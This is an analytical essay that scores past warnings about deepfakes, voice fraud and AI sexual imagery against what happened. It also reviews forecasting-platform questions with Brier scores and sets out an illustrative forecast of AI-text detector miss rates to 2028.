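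PolitiFact reached a similar conclusion about the United States in December 2024. According to Bruce Schneier, AI did not drive either of the two big false stories of the campaign's last weeks, one about immigrants eating pets and the other about the government's response to two hurricanes. But a researcher who helped build a database of political deepfakes told PolitiFact that they seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties.

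An experiment helps explain why the warnings overstated the threat. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) made new deepfakes with a professional actor and found that people believed them about as often as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. If video adds little credibility, a propagandist gains little by making a deepfake. People also often mistook a genuine video for a deepfake when it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal, a danger that most of the warnings left out.

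The RAND Forecasting Initiative compared its online forecasters with participants at a conference sponsored by the US Defense Department. The online forecasters expected AI disinformation to change things more slowly, and the 2024 election was closer to their expectation.

### Fraud and sexual imagery

Warnings about fraud have a better record. In 2019 criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that such attacks would be hard to stop because people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, a habit society can't easily give up. In early 2024 criminals used a deepfaked video call to trick an employee into sending them $25 million. Techlicious contrasts that case with political deepfakes, which journalists and others usually expose quickly, often within minutes.

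The five questions explain much of the difference. A fraudster needs to deceive one person in private for a few minutes, and leaves before anyone can check the recording. Someone spreading a political fake has to persuade many voters in public, where opponents and fact-checkers have a strong reason to examine it. Detectors for cloned voices may work well in tests, but they don't protect an employee whose company hasn't installed one.

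Detection helps least with sexual imagery, because a fake can humiliate its victim even if every viewer knows it is fake. Leibowicz and colleagues described DeepNude, a program that removed clothing from photographs, although its most realistic results still took some skill. They expected research advances to make such images easy for people with no technical knowledge to create. That forecast held, and in January 2026 xAI restricted image editing by its chatbot Grok after users had digitally undressed women in photographs. Leibowicz and colleagues also imagined a school bully who would not mind a platform removing a fake after a few hours, since the damage would be done by then. A forecast about this harm should therefore focus on who can make the images and how fast platforms remove them, rather than on detector accuracy.

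| Warning | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Schiff (2019): deepfakes will pollute the 2020 US election | Failed | Almost no deceptive use; deterrence is possible but unproven |
| Citron (2019): deepfakes could tip an election | Cannot be scored | "Could" allows any result |
| Jourová (before the 2024 elections): AI disinformation is like an "atomic bomb" | Cannot be scored | A comparison with no measurable outcome |
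| Shevlane and Dafoe (2020): society will find voice fraud hard to stop | Held | A much larger fraud by video call in 2024 |
| Leibowicz and colleagues (2021): fake sexual images will become easy to make | Held | Ordinary users made them with a chatbot |

### Questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms avoid some of this vagueness because each question has a deadline and someone has to decide the outcome. Metaculus collects probabilities from volunteers, and on Manifold people bet with play money. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

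Metaculus has resolved several relevant questions. One was whether a deepfake video about a national U.S. political candidate would get two million views during the 2018 campaign (*Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*). Another was whether a deepfake would cause real damage in 2023, which counted only if the story made the front page of a major news source (*In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage*, 2022). A third was whether, before 2025, a politician in a G20 country would blame a deepfake for losing a major election (*Will a politician claim they lost a major election*, 2023). The fourth was whether five companies would let users check for their AI content by July 2024 (*Will these AI labs launch a mechanism to enable users to understand*).

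| Question | Forecasters | Final forecast | Outcome | Brier score of final forecast | Constant forecast with the same baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate deepfake with 2 million views | 81 | 20% | No | 0.04 | 23% |
| Damaging deepfake on a front page | 211 | 75% | Yes | 0.06 | 62% |
| Politician blames defeat on a deepfake | 187 | 1% | No | 0.0001 | 65% |
| Five companies offer a check | 58 | – | No for all five | – | 50% |

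The last column is needed because a final forecast can make the forecasting look better than it was. By the last days of 2024, it was easy to see that no politician had blamed a deepfake, so a final forecast of 1% took little skill. Metaculus also publishes a baseline score that covers the whole life of a question. It is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), averaged over time, where p is the probability that forecasters gave to the actual outcome. The score on this question was −51.7, the same as for a constant forecast of 65%. That constant forecast would have a Brier score of 0.42, far worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50% throughout.

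The forecasters did no better than chance on the five companies, and the wording mattered. The answer for OpenAI was No, although OpenAI had started attaching metadata to its images months earlier. Wording can also make a question useless. Metaculus' *Before 2025, will laws be in place requiring that AI systems* (2019) drew 213 forecasters, and their final forecast was 23%, but Metaculus annulled the question. The EU had adopted such a law by then but had not yet applied it, and "in place" could have meant adopted or applied.

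Manifold's markets are smaller. In September 2025, traders in *Will a deepfake impersonating a White House official* put an 11% chance on such a fake causing a military incident within weeks. The market resolved No, for a Brier score of 0.01. *AI voice synthesis will be used to fabricate dirt*, which had 17 traders and concerned the 2024 presidential race, also resolved No. *Will there be a major deepfake scandal* stood at 26% two months before that election.

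There are too few resolved questions to judge calibration, that is, whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Even 20 independent questions at 20% would be a weak test, because a well-calibrated forecaster could easily see between one and seven come true. None of the resolved questions concerns a detector's error rate, so they provide almost no evidence of how well people forecast detection.

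Traders on Manifold's *Will photo/video "AI detection" meaningfully exist in December 2028?* put the probability at 31% in December 2025. The market's creator at first required a way to detect more than half of AI-generated photos and videos but set no limit on false positives, so a program that flagged everything would qualify. The creator later suggested judging the first 20 items in a social media feed instead, and described the criteria as a matter of "vibes". The 31% therefore can't be read as a forecast about any particular detector. The market also excludes text, partly because the creator thought AI-generated text would probably never be reliably detectable, although commercial detectors can already reliably detect it when it is unedited.

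### A worked forecast to the end of 2028

A better question would be what share of style-imitated passages of about 500 words the best detector will miss at the end of 2028, under Epoch AI's June 2026 protocol. The question should specify several details in advance. The newest main models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google write each passage in a single attempt, from five samples of an author's work. The authors are new, so that no company has trained its detector on imitations of them. Only an unqualified "AI" verdict at the default setting counts as a detection. The best detector is the one on public sale that misses the fewest imitations while flagging at most 1% of the human passages. The forecast can be scored only if someone repeats the test.

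The starting point is Pangram's result in 2026, when it missed 30 of 297 imitations, or 10.1%. Sampling error alone makes any true rate from about 8% to 13% plausible. The same test gives some idea of how far various changes could move the figure:

| Possible change | Effect on the share missed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All models imitate as well as Gemini did | Up, to about 20% | Pangram missed 20 of 99 imitations by Gemini, but only 5 of 99 by each of the others |
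| Models imitate blogs and fiction as well as scientific prose | Up, to about 25% | Pangram missed 25 of 99 scientific imitations |
| AI companies train away chatbots' habits | Up, by an unknown amount | Text from models without chat training often passes as human |
| The detector labels doubtful passages "AI" | Down, to about 6% | Pangram labelled 12 of the 30 missed passages "Mixed" |
| Detector companies train on imitations | Down, by an unknown amount | Special training helped Pangram with disguised text |
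| More companies compete | Down slightly | The forecast takes the best result of several |

On the five questions, the detector seems to have some advantages. The imitator makes more effort than an ordinary user but can't check the result against a detector and try again. Detector companies can update their products until the day of the test, and because Epoch AI published its code, they can produce as many practice imitations as they like. They also have a commercial reason to fix a weakness that customers can read about. But they can't simply lower their thresholds, because customers care about false accusations. A new chatbot could also come out just before the test, leaving them no time to retrain.

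It isn't clear whether better detectors or better imitations will have the larger effect, so an illustrative forecast can stay centred on 10%. An 80% range might run from 3% to 30%. It extends further upwards because the share can fall by at most 10 points but could rise by much more. The probabilities below are only an illustration of the method:

| Share of imitations missed | Illustrative probability |
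|---|---|
| Under 5% | 25% |
| 5% to under 15% | 45% |
| 15% to 30% | 20% |
| Over 30% | 10% |

A forecaster should revise these numbers whenever someone repeats the test. If a 2027 test with new authors found a miss rate of 4%, the forecaster should move most of the probability to the first two rows. A rate of 25% would suggest that the models were improving faster than the detectors.

Once the result is known, the Brier score for a forecast with several outcomes is the sum of the squared differences between forecast and result across all the rows. If the best detector misses 8% of imitations, the illustrative forecast scores 0.25² + 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.10², or about 0.42, while a forecast of 25% for every row scores 0.75. If the detector misses 40%, the illustrative forecast scores about 1.12, which is worse than the even forecast's 0.75, because it gave that result a low probability.
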